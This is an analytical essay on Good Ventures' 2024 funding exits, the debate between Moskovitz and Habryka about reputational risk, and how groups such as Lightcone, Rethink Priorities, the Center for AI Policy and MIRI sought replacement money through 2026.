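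Moskovitz's own comments partly support Habryka's mechanism. When Habryka suggested that Moskovitz could let Open Philanthropy judge Lightcone's work, or evaluate it himself if he had time, Moskovitz replied that time was "precisely the problem". But he also said that Good Ventures had first tried to be more selective, using a "scalpel", and that his first impressions of grants did not predict well enough which ones he would later regret. He added that he did not sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgment either, so an officer who had more time with him could still have failed to convince him.

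One commenter on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* offered another explanation for the same pattern. The commenter suspected that rich people who cannot judge unusual projects hire specialists to do it, but choose specialists with tastes similar to their own, who then learn over time to please the donor. Such staff would propose safe grants even if they could speak to the donor every day.

Another reader went through about four years of Open Philanthropy's grants and thought that nearly all those likely to help with superintelligence dated from before Karnofsky left. This is one reader's judgment, but it suggests that the change of leadership might explain some of what Habryka blamed on the donors. Habryka also criticised Open Philanthropy itself. When a listener took him to mean that it would do a fine job without Good Ventures' constraints, Habryka said that was not his view and that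 Open Philanthropy had made serious mistakes of its own.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates what each of these arguments implies. Suppose a grant costs $1 million and does $3 million worth of good, for a gain of $2 million if nothing goes wrong. A scandal would do $50 million worth of damage. The donor would suffer $10 million through lost influence and harm to other projects, and the wider field would suffer $40 million as officials stopped taking calls and talented people went elsewhere.

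The grant's expected value is $2 million minus $50 million times the probability of a scandal. At a 5% risk, the expected damage is $2.5 million, so the grant has an expected loss of $0.5 million. At a 1% risk, the expected damage is $0.5 million, so the grant has an expected gain of $1.5 million. The grant breaks even at a 4% risk.

| Whose losses count | Risk of scandal | Expected damage | Result |
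|---|---|---|---|
| The large donor's and the field's ($50 million) | 1% | $0.5 million | gain of $1.5 million |
| The large donor's and the field's ($50 million) | 5% | $2.5 million | loss of $0.5 million |
| A new donor's alone ($5 million) | 5% | $0.25 million | gain of $1.75 million |
| The new donor's and the field's ($45 million) | 5% | $2.25 million | loss of $0.25 million |

Suppose the donor considers ten such grants in an unpopular category. Eight carry a 1% risk and two carry a 21% risk, so the average is 5%. A donor who knows only the average will refuse all ten. That avoids the $5 million loss from funding them all, but gives up the $12 million gain from funding only the eight safe ones. A donor can therefore turn down many good grants even when its estimate of the category's average risk is correct.

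The example also shows why trust matters as much as contact. If an officer correctly identifies the eight safe grants and the donor believes the officer, the field gets the full $12 million. If the officer also lets one of the risky grants through, the gain falls to $3.5 million. If both get through, the result is the $5 million loss. Moskovitz believed that he and Open Philanthropy had made too many such errors. If he was right, broad exclusions were a reasonable response, even though they gave up the value of the safe grants.

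The donor who refuses at a 5% risk need not be selfish. With these numbers, a donor who counted only his own $10 million loss would accept any risk below 20%, so the one who refuses at 5% is also counting the damage to everyone else. Moskovitz's withdrawn comment about damage to the movement described this kind of caution. Real donors may value their own peace of mind much more than this example assumes, in which case selfish and unselfish motives could lead to the same refusal.

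### Whether more donors would spread the cost or ignore it

Moskovitz repeatedly wrote that he wanted other people to fund the work Good Ventures was leaving. He argued that having more donors would spread the responsibility, as well as the effort of making decisions, persuading people and defending grants.

One commenter doubted that the field could have both more donors and better public relations, because new funders might care less than Good Ventures about the standing of the whole movement. FTX had quickly funded things that looked bad, and that the commenter thought were bad, and this had reflected poorly on Open Philanthropy too. The commenter also expected reporters to keep describing Lightcone's venue as an effective altruist one, whoever paid for it. Moskovitz agreed only that spreading grants across funders reduced some of the risks, some of the time.

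In the example, a new donor with less at stake might lose only $5 million from a scandal. If that donor ignored the field's $40 million loss, a grant with a 5% risk of scandal would seem to have an expected gain of $1.75 million. But the field would still bear its share of the risk, so the grant would have an expected loss of $0.25 million for everyone combined.

The commenter's worry is therefore sound, but it applies more to careless donors than to additional ones. A careful newcomer with time to study all ten grants could fund the eight safe ones that Good Ventures had refused. If three donors each look after a third of the grants, each has less work, but a scandal at any grantee may still embarrass all three. More donors could therefore help Moskovitz a great deal if he was mainly tired, but they could make things worse if he was mainly worried about the movement's reputation.

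Other donors would help only if they were really independent. Moskovitz argued that his power over Open Philanthropy came from the lack of other donors, not from formal control. He offered to leave its board, or to enlarge it so his vote counted for less. Habryka still thought that staff would consider Moskovitz's preferences when advising other donors. He suggested that if a donor with more than about $200 million arrived, some staff should leave and set up a new organisation. Another commenter thought Habryka was too pessimistic, since many think tanks begin with a single funder and gradually earn a separate reputation.

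### Whether an endowment would shield the giver

A forum user suggested that Good Ventures could create an independent donor by making a single large gift to a legally separate organisation, which would then make its own grants. If one of those grants caused a scandal, Good Ventures could say that it had no control over the decision.

Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team told him, "politely and quite correctly", that it was naive to expect critics to accept such an answer. As evidence, he said that people in San Francisco still blamed him over the district attorney Chesa Boudin because of an earlier grant to a group that later supported Boudin.

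The Boudin case shows that blame can reach a donor through an intermediary and persist after a public correction. It is weaker evidence about whether an endowment would protect a donor, because the group was an ordinary grantee and people in San Francisco may have found it easy to believe that a local billionaire had backed a local politician. An endowed organisation with its own board and ten years of its own decisions might shield its founder better.

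Habryka agreed that Good Ventures would still take some of the blame. He also disliked adding layers between a donor and the work to hide the association, because he thought it reduced trust. But he favoured an endowment, since it would make the field's funding more diverse. He thought the remaining risk to Moskovitz's reputation was not a good altruistic reason to reject one, though Moskovitz was entitled to do so with his own money.

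Even a fairly effective shield would change little in the example. If an endowment halved the giver's own loss from $10 million to $5 million, a scandal would still cost $45 million in total, and the highest acceptable risk would rise from 4% to only about 4.4%. An endowment's greatest advantage may be that it would take up less of the donor's attention. But it would not help a donor who did not want to fund certain platforms, because he could not stop the money once he had given it away. Moskovitz did not rule out returning to the idea in some years if the field could not attract real alternatives.

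### Whether caution drives people away

Habryka had argued that unusual ideas attracted donors and talent, and that Good Ventures' retreat would drive both away. Besides Tallinn, he meant donors such as Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. He thought that institutions such as LessWrong and research on decision theory, uploaded minds and space settlement had played a large part in attracting them. He also expected that a donor who visibly gave in to reputational threats would receive more of them.

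A commenter made a similar case about animals. Effective altruists had been willing to consider odd ideas, such as stunning shrimp before slaughter, and the commenter believed some of these were now among the most cost-effective ways to help animals. Other groups were already working on ordinary ideas, such as corporate campaigns for chickens, before the movement's money arrived. The commenter also thought Wild Animal Initiative now looked to most outsiders like a normal scientific organisation. On this view, a subject may need support while it still sounds strange to become respectable later.

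Moskovitz drew the opposite conclusion from the evidence. He suggested that if a major donor was withdrawing because he found the community's ideas and conduct unattractive, Habryka could treat this as evidence of how other important people might react. Instead, he said, Habryka seemed to conclude that "it is the constituents who are wrong". Habryka accepted that he should change his mind somewhat, but said losing Moskovitz's goodwill did not settle whether the work was right.

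Neither man could show how many donors or researchers his approach would win. In the example, funding the grant would be the better choice up to a risk of 6% if every refusal put off supporters worth $1 million to the field, but only up to 2% if every such grant put them off instead. At a risk of 5%, the right decision therefore depends on how supporters would react, which nobody in the argument had measured.

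Another critic of Open Philanthropy was generally comfortable with funders playing politics but thought its caution had failed to achieve its own aims. The critic would have been more sympathetic if the caution had brought a strong reputation and real influence. Instead, the critic thought, Open Philanthropy had a poor reputation among many journalists and policy people, partly because of unfair campaigns against anyone worried about AI and partly because it seemed indirect and secretive. This was the critic's impression, and Open Philanthropy's reputation might have been even worse if it had been less careful.

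### The chilling effect

Moskovitz acknowledged a chilling effect after Habryka told him how people around Open Philanthropy were reacting. In the same comment, he asked Habryka to distinguish Open Philanthropy from the people who worked there. As far as he knew, nobody had lost their job over the dispute, and many staff agreed with Habryka rather than with him. Habryka offered to send examples of the effect over the following months and years, along with ideas for reducing it, as long as doing so did not make the effect worse. Moskovitz later left the forum, which had been the most public place for that conversation.

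The effect is hard to document because it consists of things people decide not to do. The critic who was comfortable with politics described a culture of "checking-in" with others before acting, where people criticised action more readily than inaction. The critic also believed that Open Philanthropy's longtermist grantees had to be people who would not say anything weird or controversial.

Muehlhauser's comments, posted as lukeprog, are some evidence against the broadest version of this claim. When readers doubted that Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticised the leading AI companies, he posted a colleague's list of examples. Habryka found a mistake, and Muehlhauser confirmed that two of the people listed were journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. Even without those two, the list showed that some people connected to Open Philanthropy freely criticised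 powerful companies.

Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy was willing to work with people who were highly critical of it. He thought this was much less true of Good Ventures, and that public criticism of Moskovitz, its donor, could well affect whether a grant went through. He did not name a grant that had failed for this reason. Even if Good Ventures never punished anyone, applicants who believed him could still keep quiet.

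### Support or clear notice

Few critics argued that Moskovitz was obliged to fund work he did not believe in. Jason, who had asked in reply to lukeprog's post for clear notice of the right-of-center restriction, thought it generally wrong to criticise donors for refusing to fund things that conflicted with their values.

MacAskill went further in the donors' defence in a post prompted by Moskovitz's departure from the forum. He had approached many very rich people over the years, and almost all had given nothing or only a tiny fraction of their wealth, chosen less important causes, or trusted their own quick opinions over expert grantmakers. He thought Good Ventures should get about 99 parts praise to 1 part criticism, and that the actual ratio was probably the reverse. He held this view even though he probably disagreed with the exits, which also made his own research organisation, Forethought,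 unlikely to receive Good Ventures' money. A reader asked what people should do if they thought a donor was causing harm, rather than just doing less good than it could. Habryka believed Good Ventures was causing harm, which helps explain why he did not consider gratitude a sufficient response.

Moskovitz had decided to be "less legible" rather than give critics more to attack. An anonymous commenter warned him that secrecy also damages a reputation, since neutral observers may distrust a funder that makes large decisions without explaining them. Moskovitz's experience in the discussion supports both his fear and the warning. He had explained himself at length, and readers still reduced his reasons to public relations.

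Another commenter wanted Good Ventures or Open Philanthropy to tell other donors which work they were no longer funding and what dangers they saw in it. In the example, this would be more useful than a general invitation to step in, because a new donor who learns only that a large donor has left a category cannot tell the eight safe grants from the two dangerous ones, and may refuse them all or fund them all. Open Philanthropy could have shared what its officers knew with other donors privately, without prompting more debate on the forum.

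## 2024 to 2026: how research and community groups replaced the money

When Good Ventures announced its exits, it hoped other donors would take on some of the work. Five months later, there were only scattered reports of whether they had. On 4 November 2024, Tremlett asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum whether their organisations had lost money because of the change and whether they had replaced it. Tremlett already knew of one success, the research group Wild Animal Initiative, which had announced that another foundation, the Navigation Fund, would fill its funding gap through 2026.

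Three of the answers came from people who help to run organisations. Kieran Greig described losses at Rethink Priorities, and Jamie Harris described the end of grants for work with high-school students. Austin Chen wrote about Manifold and its sister projects, which had never received Open Philanthropy money. Much of the discussion then turned to whether Open Philanthropy would fund conservatives.

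There were too few answers to measure the loss. Nobody outside the two funders had a list of affected grantees, so nobody could work out what share had replied. Groups that had closed might have had no one left to answer, and groups that still hoped for Open Philanthropy's support had a reason to keep quiet. Tremlett added a note that the question was not "a rhetorical dig at Good Ventures", which suggests that even asking it felt delicate. Some groups were probably still spending their last grants. On the other hand, people with a grievance may have been keener to post than people who had quietly found another donor. The finances of individual groups are better evidence, although only a few have described theirs in detail.

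### Lightcone and the FTX estate

Before its troubles, Lightcone got most of its money from Open Philanthropy, the Future Fund and SFF. It had expanded because it assumed such money would remain easy to find. It bought a Berkeley hotel for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million turning it into Lighthaven. Habryka had not planned for the venue to break even. He said FTX had never paid for Lighthaven directly but had encouraged Lightcone to grow aggressively.

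Habryka put FTX's grants to Lightcone at around $4 million, while the estate put them at almost $5 million. The payments ran from March to October 2022, well within the period that a bankruptcy estate can examine. Lightcone had spent nearly all of the money on the agreed work by the time FTX failed. Habryka said that Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000, most of its assets and cash, and that the estate rejected the offer without a counter-offer and later sued.

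By late 2024, Lightcone Infrastructure and the FTX estate had settled. Lightcone reported that it had returned about half of what FTX gave it and spent another 15% on legal fees. Based on Habryka's figure of $4 million, that is about $2 million returned and $600,000 in legal fees. Habryka spent most of his energy in 2023 on the case. He had also wanted to start a research institute on humanity's long-term future, but the lawsuit made Lightcone a poor place for new projects.

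Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Corporation, a company that works for him, provided $1.7 million towards the settlement. They treated most of this as an advance on future gifts. When SFF recommends a grant to Lightcone, Tallinn pays half and withholds the rest, until the withheld halves reach $1.29 million. Lightcone therefore receives only half of the first $2.58 million that SFF recommends.

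SFF was already an awkward source of money for Lightcone. Its rules stop recommenders from assessing groups they are too close to, and Habryka estimated that about half usually had to stand aside because they were friends of Lightcone's staff. Tallinn, the main donor Lightcone had left, was also its largest creditor. According to the estate's complaint, a company he owned had lent $20 million for the purchase and renovation of Lighthaven.

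### Lightcone without Open Philanthropy

Lightcone had lost Open Philanthropy's support for everything except LessWrong before Good Ventures' announcement. In the comments on Open Philanthropy's June 2024 post, Habryka said this was a large part of why he stopped working on Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to help new donors find good projects and make the field less dependent on Good Ventures.

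Good Ventures' exit then made LessWrong ineligible for its funding too. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, commented under Lightcone's appeal that the exit came before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to continue its support and at what level. He was unsure what it would have decided. His comment is good evidence that Good Ventures' policy ended the decision process, but it does not show how much money Lightcone would otherwise have received.

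Rose did think LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety. In 2020 Open Philanthropy had surveyed roughly 200 people doing promising work on catastrophic risks about what had helped them get there. It then divided each organisation's costs by its weighted influence on those people. LessWrong cost $46 per point of influence, compared with $88 for the careers service 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum. Rose stressed that these figures were rough and captured harm poorly, because the people surveyed were ones the field had helped. He also guessed that the value of extra money would fall faster at LessWrong than at most other grantees, because LessWrong's users write most of its content.

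### Appeals to readers

Lightcone began asking the public for money in June 2023, according to LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure*, a year before Good Ventures announced its exits. That year Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each, the writer Scott Alexander gave $100,000 and Patrick LaVictoire gave $50,000. Lightcone's spending fell from $8 million a year to $3 million, though part of the drop must be due to the end of building work at Lighthaven.

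In late 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and asked for $3 million to cover the next 12 months. The first million would fund it until May 2025, the second until November and the third until the end of the year. It offered donors T-shirts and bench plaques for $1,000 each, then doubled the price of the plaques because it was running out of benches. It also named a garden after a supporter who gave $150,000.

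The appeal closed on 19 January 2025 with just over $2.1 million. Habryka thought that raising less than $2 million would probably have meant closure or very deep cuts. Many gifts came from people who used the site. One reader described nine stages of deliberation before giving $1,000, and another, who could not spare that much, gave $10. Lightcone Infrastructure also appealed on Manifund, a website where donors can back charitable projects, but raised only $82,005 towards a goal of $1 million.

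Asking the public for money also opened Lightcone's budget to public questions. Lightcone planned to spend $1.4 million on six core staff, and a pseudonymous reader asked whether it had considered halving their salaries, which averaged about $230,000. Lightcone's policy is to pay roughly 70% of what its staff could earn in industry, and Rose had noted that staff were already taking large pay cuts. A foundation officer might have asked about salaries in private, but Lightcone now had to satisfy hundreds of people who could ask in public.

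The money lasted about as long as planned. In 2025 Lightcone spent $3.1 million of donations: about $1.7 million on LessWrong and other projects, $400,000 on Lighthaven's shortfall, and $1 million on a loan payment it had put off from 2024. It avoided new borrowing for that payment because SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects in the effective altruism community, provided extra money mid-year.

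In December 2025 Lightcone had less than a month of funding left and appealed for donations again. It needed about $2 million to carry on as before. Habryka expected to shut Lightcone down and sell Lighthaven if the appeal raised less than about $1.4 million. SFF offered to match donations of up to $2.6 million at 25%, but Tallinn's withholding halved the rate to 12.5%, which limited the match to $325,000.

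In June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) showed $1,457,155 raised, which was 73% of the goal and only about $57,000 more than Lightcone needed to survive. The actual total may be higher, because Lightcone encourages large donors to give by bank transfer and also accepts shares and cryptocurrency directly. Two years after Good Ventures' announcement, Lightcone was still raising its budget one year at a time.

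### Rent as a replacement for grants

Lightcone has done better at earning money. Habryka published *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings* in September 2023, inviting outside groups to rent the venue. Lighthaven's revenue was about $1.8 million in 2024, above the $1 million he had forecast, and about $3.2 million in 2025. The increase of about $1.4 million equals the amount Lightcone needed from donors to survive 2026. But the increase also brought new costs, and the venue's revenue did not cover its costs in either year.

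Lightcone asked groups it already knew for the most they would pay, then charged halfway between that and its own extra cost of hosting the event. If an event cost Lightcone an extra $40,000 and was worth $80,000 to the organiser, the price was $60,000. The reader who asked about salaries suggested charging regular clients nearly the full $80,000, since they would lose their whole benefit if Lighthaven closed. That would help Lightcone's budget, but many of the clients were charities, so some of the extra money would come from their budgets.

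Lighthaven's rental income also depends on a few customers. MATS, an AI safety research training programme that Good Ventures had supported in 2022, accounted for about $1.2 million of Lighthaven's revenue in 2025 and then decided to move its next summer programme elsewhere. Good Ventures would not fund Lightcone, but it did fund groups that might rent Lighthaven, so some of its money may have reached Lightcone as rent. A donor that wants to avoid funding a platform can stop its own grants to the venue much more easily than it can control where its grantees hold events.

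### Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities lost funding in particular subject areas, namely shrimp, insects, wild animals and, by Greig's estimate, digital minds. Open Philanthropy kept funding its global health work and agreed to match up to $400,000 of donations to that team through 2027. Lightcone, by contrast, could not get a grant even for work unrelated to building up the rationalist community.

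Good Ventures had supported much of Rethink Priorities' recent research on invertebrates. By November 2024 the Navigation Fund had promised to keep the insect work going through 2026. Greig told Tremlett that the other invertebrate projects and the wild animal work still had no secure funding. He worried most about what would happen after the next year or two.

A year later, Rethink Priorities expected to spend about $915,000 on invertebrate projects through the end of 2026, all of it from gifts earmarked for invertebrates. Greig had not said how much Good Ventures used to give, so it is unclear what share of the lost funding other donors had replaced. Rethink Priorities did not plan to add any of its general funds, partly because it had few to spare and partly because of the preferences of several important donors, even though those donors had not formally restricted their gifts.

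One supporter saw an advantage in having no general funds in the invertebrate budget. If a charity pays for a project partly from general funds, a new gift for that project may free those funds for something else. Because the invertebrate budget had none, a donor who cared about insects could be more confident that an extra dollar would add to the work. The disadvantage is that if the earmarked gifts stop, there is no other money to keep the researchers employed.

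Funding for research on digital minds was less secure. In late 2024 Greig reported some replacement funds but no long-term commitments. The Rethink Priorities team that does this research held $445,000 in restricted assets at the end of September 2025 and expected to spend $825,000 that year. At that rate its reserves would last about six and a half months, short of the organization's target of at least twelve. The team also works on other subjects, and the $445,000 excludes any later grants.

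The work continued in 2025, when the team built a model that combines rival theories of consciousness to assess AI systems, and estimated how many digital minds might exist by 2050. For 2026, it sought up to $2 million across all its subjects, including $130,000 to study how law and policy should respond if AI systems became conscious.

In May 2025, other researchers in the field gained a new place to apply for funding. *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (zdgroff, 2025) announced a consortium of the Navigation Fund, Macroscopic Ventures and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. The consortium offered research fellowships, support for people changing careers and grants for applied projects. The announcement came eleven months after Good Ventures declined to enter the area and about four months before Good Ventures said it would consider such grants.

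Earmarked grants are a poor substitute for the flexible funding that starts unusual research. Rethink Priorities says flexible funding got its early work on digital consciousness started, as well as its project comparing the moral importance of different animals, but its main institutional donors usually do not give flexible money. The replacement donors could therefore sustain an unusual line of research once it existed, but the next unusual idea might struggle to get its first few months of funding.

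### Manifund and Manifest

Chen, who helped found Manifold, Manifund and the Manifest conference, wrote that none of them ever received Open Philanthropy money. He thought Open Philanthropy at first found the projects too hard to understand. Later, the projects became more established and Open Philanthropy hired a full-time grantmaker for forecasting, but Chen "would speculate" that by then it saw them as too great a reputational risk, partly because of Manifest's choice of speakers, which the press had also attacked.

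Chen's speculation is plausible, but he did not describe an application that Open Philanthropy had rejected or a conversation in which its staff gave this reason. A grantmaker could also have decided that prediction markets were less useful than other forecasting work, or that a conference could cover its own costs. If concern about reputation did keep donors from funding these projects, a count of cancelled grants would miss that loss.

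By late 2024 Chen's team had held Manifest twice at Lightcone's venue, Lighthaven, and organised another conference there, The Curve. He credited Lightcone with guiding his inexperienced team through catering, security and equipment. Lightcone's difficulties could therefore have affected projects that relied on the venue but had never been funded by Good Ventures.

### Speed, duration and the cost of asking

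The replacements differed most in how long they lasted and how much work it took to get them.

| Work | Replacement | How soon | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild Animal Initiative | Navigation Fund filled the gap | Within five months | Through 2026 |
| Rethink Priorities, insects | Navigation Fund | Within five months | Through 2026 |
| Rethink Priorities, digital minds | Some funds, amount unknown | Partly within five months | No long-term commitment in late 2024 |
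| Lightcone | Individual donors, SFF and rent | From 2023, never fully | About a year at a time |

A single foundation can rescue a group quickly and easily, but the group then depends on that foundation. If the Navigation Fund did not renew its commitments after 2026, two of the field's research groups would again be looking for money at the same time.

Small donors are less likely to leave all at once, but they take far more staff time. A charity needs a thousand gifts of $2,000 to raise $2 million. Lightcone's June 2023 appeal has an estimated reading time of one minute on LessWrong, while its December 2025 appeal has one of 52 minutes. At Rethink Priorities, a supporter offered $2,000 to plan a study comparing the welfare of different species. Staff promised to follow up by email, but the supporter later had to ask whether they still intended to.

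The new money had other limits besides Tallinn's withholding and the preferences of Rethink Priorities' general donors. The EA Infrastructure Fund helped Lightcone in 2025 but was about to become part of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Habryka doubted that the fund would give again, because he expected its new leaders to be much more wary of being associated with Lightcone.

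## 2023 to 2026: how advocacy groups raised money elsewhere

Donor caution does not necessarily explain why an advocacy group has no money from Good Ventures. The group may have lost earlier support, applied without success, or never applied. If it never applied, the donors made no decision about it, and their caution mattered only if it discouraged the group from applying.

The table sorts four groups this way. Applications normally went to Open Philanthropy, so Good Ventures may never have seen the ones that failed.

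| Group | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Probably lost support, then received a gift from Moskovitz | Habryka's account of the loss; MIRI's announcement of the gift |
| Center for AI Policy | Applied, and Open Philanthropy refused | The rejection email, which the group's director published |
| PauseAI US | Probably applied without success | Its director's complaint about Open Philanthropy |
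| ControlAI | Unknown | No known account of an application |

There is little evidence that MIRI lost support. Habryka listed it among the groups that could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy, and he thought Open Philanthropy had funded almost all of them, directly or indirectly, in 2022. MIRI was mainly a technical research group until about 2022, so losing that funding would be weak evidence of how donors treat advocacy.

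None of the four is clearly a group that never asked, but such groups are hard to find because they have no rejection to report. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, gave some reasons a group might look elsewhere. A policy group outside the United States may be better off with local funders, and some organisations prefer donors without Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to AI companies. A group that campaigns against those companies could reasonably prefer such donors.

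### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress for binding AI safety laws. It started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics, and reached its full size of ten staff in January 2025. Its model law would have required developers of the most advanced AI systems to hire private auditors. A small government office would have checked the audits and could have blocked a system's release.

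CAIP's director, the lawyer Jason Green-Lowe, described its work and money troubles in a public appeal in May 2025. CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional staff, and three offices had accepted its changes to their draft bills, though none of those bills passed. It did not ask for a pause in AI development, because Green-Lowe had found that congressional staff met the idea with blank stares and soon ended the meeting. CAIP combined quiet meetings with an openly ambitious demand, so its approach fell between inside and outside work.

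In 2024 CAIP raised money easily. Several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe estimated that finding a new employee took about 80 hours of work, while raising that person's pay for a year took about one hour. In 2025 its funding fell by more than half. It needed at least $1.6 million a year, or $133,000 a month, and had about $150,000 left.

By then, Green-Lowe had applied unsuccessfully to Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, MIRI and Scott Alexander, among others. He still hoped for money from five sources, including SFF, which had supported CAIP several times, and the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk and makes grants. But he calculated that even if all five gave generously, CAIP would barely cover its costs for the year.

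The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) did not receive the money in time. Its *AI Policy Weekly #77* describes staff finishing their last projects, including an estimate of what the model law would cost government and industry. By June 2025, Green-Lowe could no longer pay anyone and CAIP had ceased operations, although he kept the legal entity and the website in case money appeared.

### The reasons funders gave for refusing

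Green-Lowe published Open Philanthropy's rejection email in full. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's thinking on policy but doubted its "political aptitudes". It found CAIP's lobbying record stronger than it had first thought, but not strong enough to make a compelling case. It also mentioned an "especially high bar" for organisations of CAIP's legal type, because "heightened sensitivities and less favorable tax treatment make donor dollars scarce".

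CAIP was a 501(c)(4), a type of US non-profit that can lobby much more freely than an ordinary charity. Donors to a 501(c)(4) cannot deduct their gifts from their taxable income, and many foundations, donor-advised funds and employers' matching schemes cannot give to one. Such a group would therefore have fewer potential donors even if none worried about their reputations. The word "sensitivities" comes closer to describing reputational concerns, but it could also cover legal risk or fear of antagonising politicians.

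Longview told CAIP that it was doing good work, but that Longview's donors could not fund every promising opportunity in AI policy. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund thought political advocacy in general was unpromising. Another feared that CAIP was confusing ordinary AI failures with the possibility of AI killing everyone, and that it would give up honesty for influence. This manager wanted CAIP to be more candid about catastrophe, while a donor afraid of looking extreme would want the opposite.

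CAIP also had problems of its own. A former staff member wrote that it had hired too quickly, put people in roles that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Disagreement over its direction contributed to two founding members leaving early. Several people who knew the funders told the staff member that these problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. Green-Lowe thought funders had given too much weight to co-founder Thomas Larsen's departure in spring 2024. Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and doubted that CAIP could achieve its mission in the time left.

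The number of refusals may make the case against CAIP look stronger than it was, because a few well-connected critics could have influenced several of the decisions. Some funders told Green-Lowe they had heard from third parties that CAIP was a poor use of money, and one SFF recommender admitted to deferring mainly to people in Washington. A commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal defended this deference, arguing that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a lobbying group is offending people and that those who know often want to remain anonymous. That is a fair defence of the funders, but their deference left CAIP unable to answer the criticism.

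Reputation is an especially poor explanation for MIRI's refusal. MIRI's public message about AI was starker than CAIP's, and MIRI was spending far more than it took in. Alexander had also been willing to support Lightcone.

### Green-Lowe's argument that funders neglect advocacy

Green-Lowe set out a broader explanation in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a seven-post series. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and argued that the ratio should be reversed because somebody has to turn good policy ideas into legal language, explain them to congressional staff and find allies who will support them. He guessed that an average congressional staff member had only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. About a dozen good ideas already needed advocates, so he thought another lobbyist would usually achieve more than another paper.

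He attributed the imbalance to the people who choose grants. At five large AI safety funders, he counted four staff with a research background for every one with political advocacy experience, and found nobody who had made grants outside the effective altruism movement. Grantmakers with a research background may find research easier to recognise and judge. He also objected that the funders had no detailed written scoring system, which let grantmakers follow their tastes without noticing.

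His remedy was to publish criteria and award points for meeting them, as he had done for five years while helping assess applications for homelessness services. One possible measure was the number of "micro-dooms" prevented, each being a one-in-a-million chance of an AI catastrophe. A project that reduced the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points would prevent 100 micro-dooms. If CAIP had achieved that with a year's budget of $1.6 million, preventing each micro-doom would have cost $16,000.

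Nobody knows how to measure how many micro-dooms a lobbying group prevents. The grantmaker who had suggested this unit to Green-Lowe later decided that funders mostly had to rely on their best judgment. Another grantmaker feared that if funders counted meetings, groups would arrange hundreds of useless ones. Green-Lowe replied that a good scoring system could also measure the quality of the meetings, and that funders could overrule the score when they had a reason.

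Even if advocates are scarce, the next one also may not be worth funding. A bad campaign can do more harm than a bad research paper, which usually just wastes money. It can turn AI safety into a partisan cause or help pass a flawed law that lasts for decades. The former CAIP staff member took this danger seriously but thought funders had set the bar too high. Some also worried that one group's meetings used up time that politicians might have given to a better group. The staff member replied that meetings could also increase politicians' interest. Representative Bill Foster, for example, had toured CAIP's demonstrations of AI risks and later attended other AI safety events.

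The staff member's best guess was that 2.5% of AI safety funding, or about $20 million of $800 million a year, went to direct advocacy. The true share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%, because funders do not publish all their grants and may be especially likely to leave out political ones.

A preference for research could explain a low share without any fear of bad publicity, but not why CAIP suddenly fell out of favour, since grantmakers' backgrounds had presumably changed little between 2024 and 2025.

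### MIRI and Moskovitz's $10 million

MIRI has had more success raising money for a public message. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will die. According to MIRI (2025), its main period of technical research ran from 2000 to about 2022, and it then turned to warning people about the race to build such AI.

MIRI could afford this change because it had savings. It spent $6.5 million in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2026), which cites MIRI's tax filing. The same page lists MIRI's revenue that year as only $1.5 million. MIRI had planned a public fundraiser, its first since 2019, but dropped the plan because it still had just over two years of reserves (MIRI, 2024).

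MIRI held a fundraiser in December 2025 with a target of $6 million. SFF promised to match the first $1.6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, nearly a third of it on the last day of the year. With SFF's match, the total was $3.4 million, roughly half a year of spending at the 2024 rate.

MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 looking for more money, but an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million in January, and Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. The table shows how much each source contributed to the $16.3 million total.

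| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million | 61% |
| Anonymous donor | $2.9 million | 18% |
| About 350 individual donors | $1.8 million | 11% |
| SFF match | $1.6 million | 10% |

Small gifts made up less than 11% of the total, because about 50 of the 350 donors gave roughly $5,000 or more. These gifts still helped MIRI earn SFF's match, and 195 of the donors were new. But MIRI's financial security now came mainly from the man whose caution had worried many other groups.

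Moskovitz's gift is the best evidence in these cases that he would pay for an alarming public message about AI. MIRI also has close ties to the rationalist community, which he had said in 2024 he no longer wanted to be responsible for. MIRI thanked him by name and did not mention Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, so the gift may reflect his own judgment more directly than an ordinary grant would. It does not show what he would have done in 2024, since he could have changed his mind about MIRI or about how urgent the danger was.

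### PauseAI US and ControlAI

PauseAI US, part of the wider PauseAI movement, organises volunteers and lobbies for an international treaty to pause the development of the most powerful AI systems. CAIP thought Congress would not even discuss such a demand. SFF was one of PauseAI US's early supporters. In 2024 SFF gave it several speculation grants, which are quick awards made ahead of the main round, but nothing in the main round. PauseAI US had not expected this, and in November it had only enough money to last until the end of the year (PauseAI US, 2024).

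PauseAI US asked the public for enough money to continue until mid-2025. Manifund's page *PauseAI US* lists one gift of $90,000, while the next largest was $5,000. The group withdrew $100,000 in two transfers, so one person or organisation provided most of the money it raised there. An appeal to the public can therefore leave a group almost as dependent on one donor as a foundation grant would.

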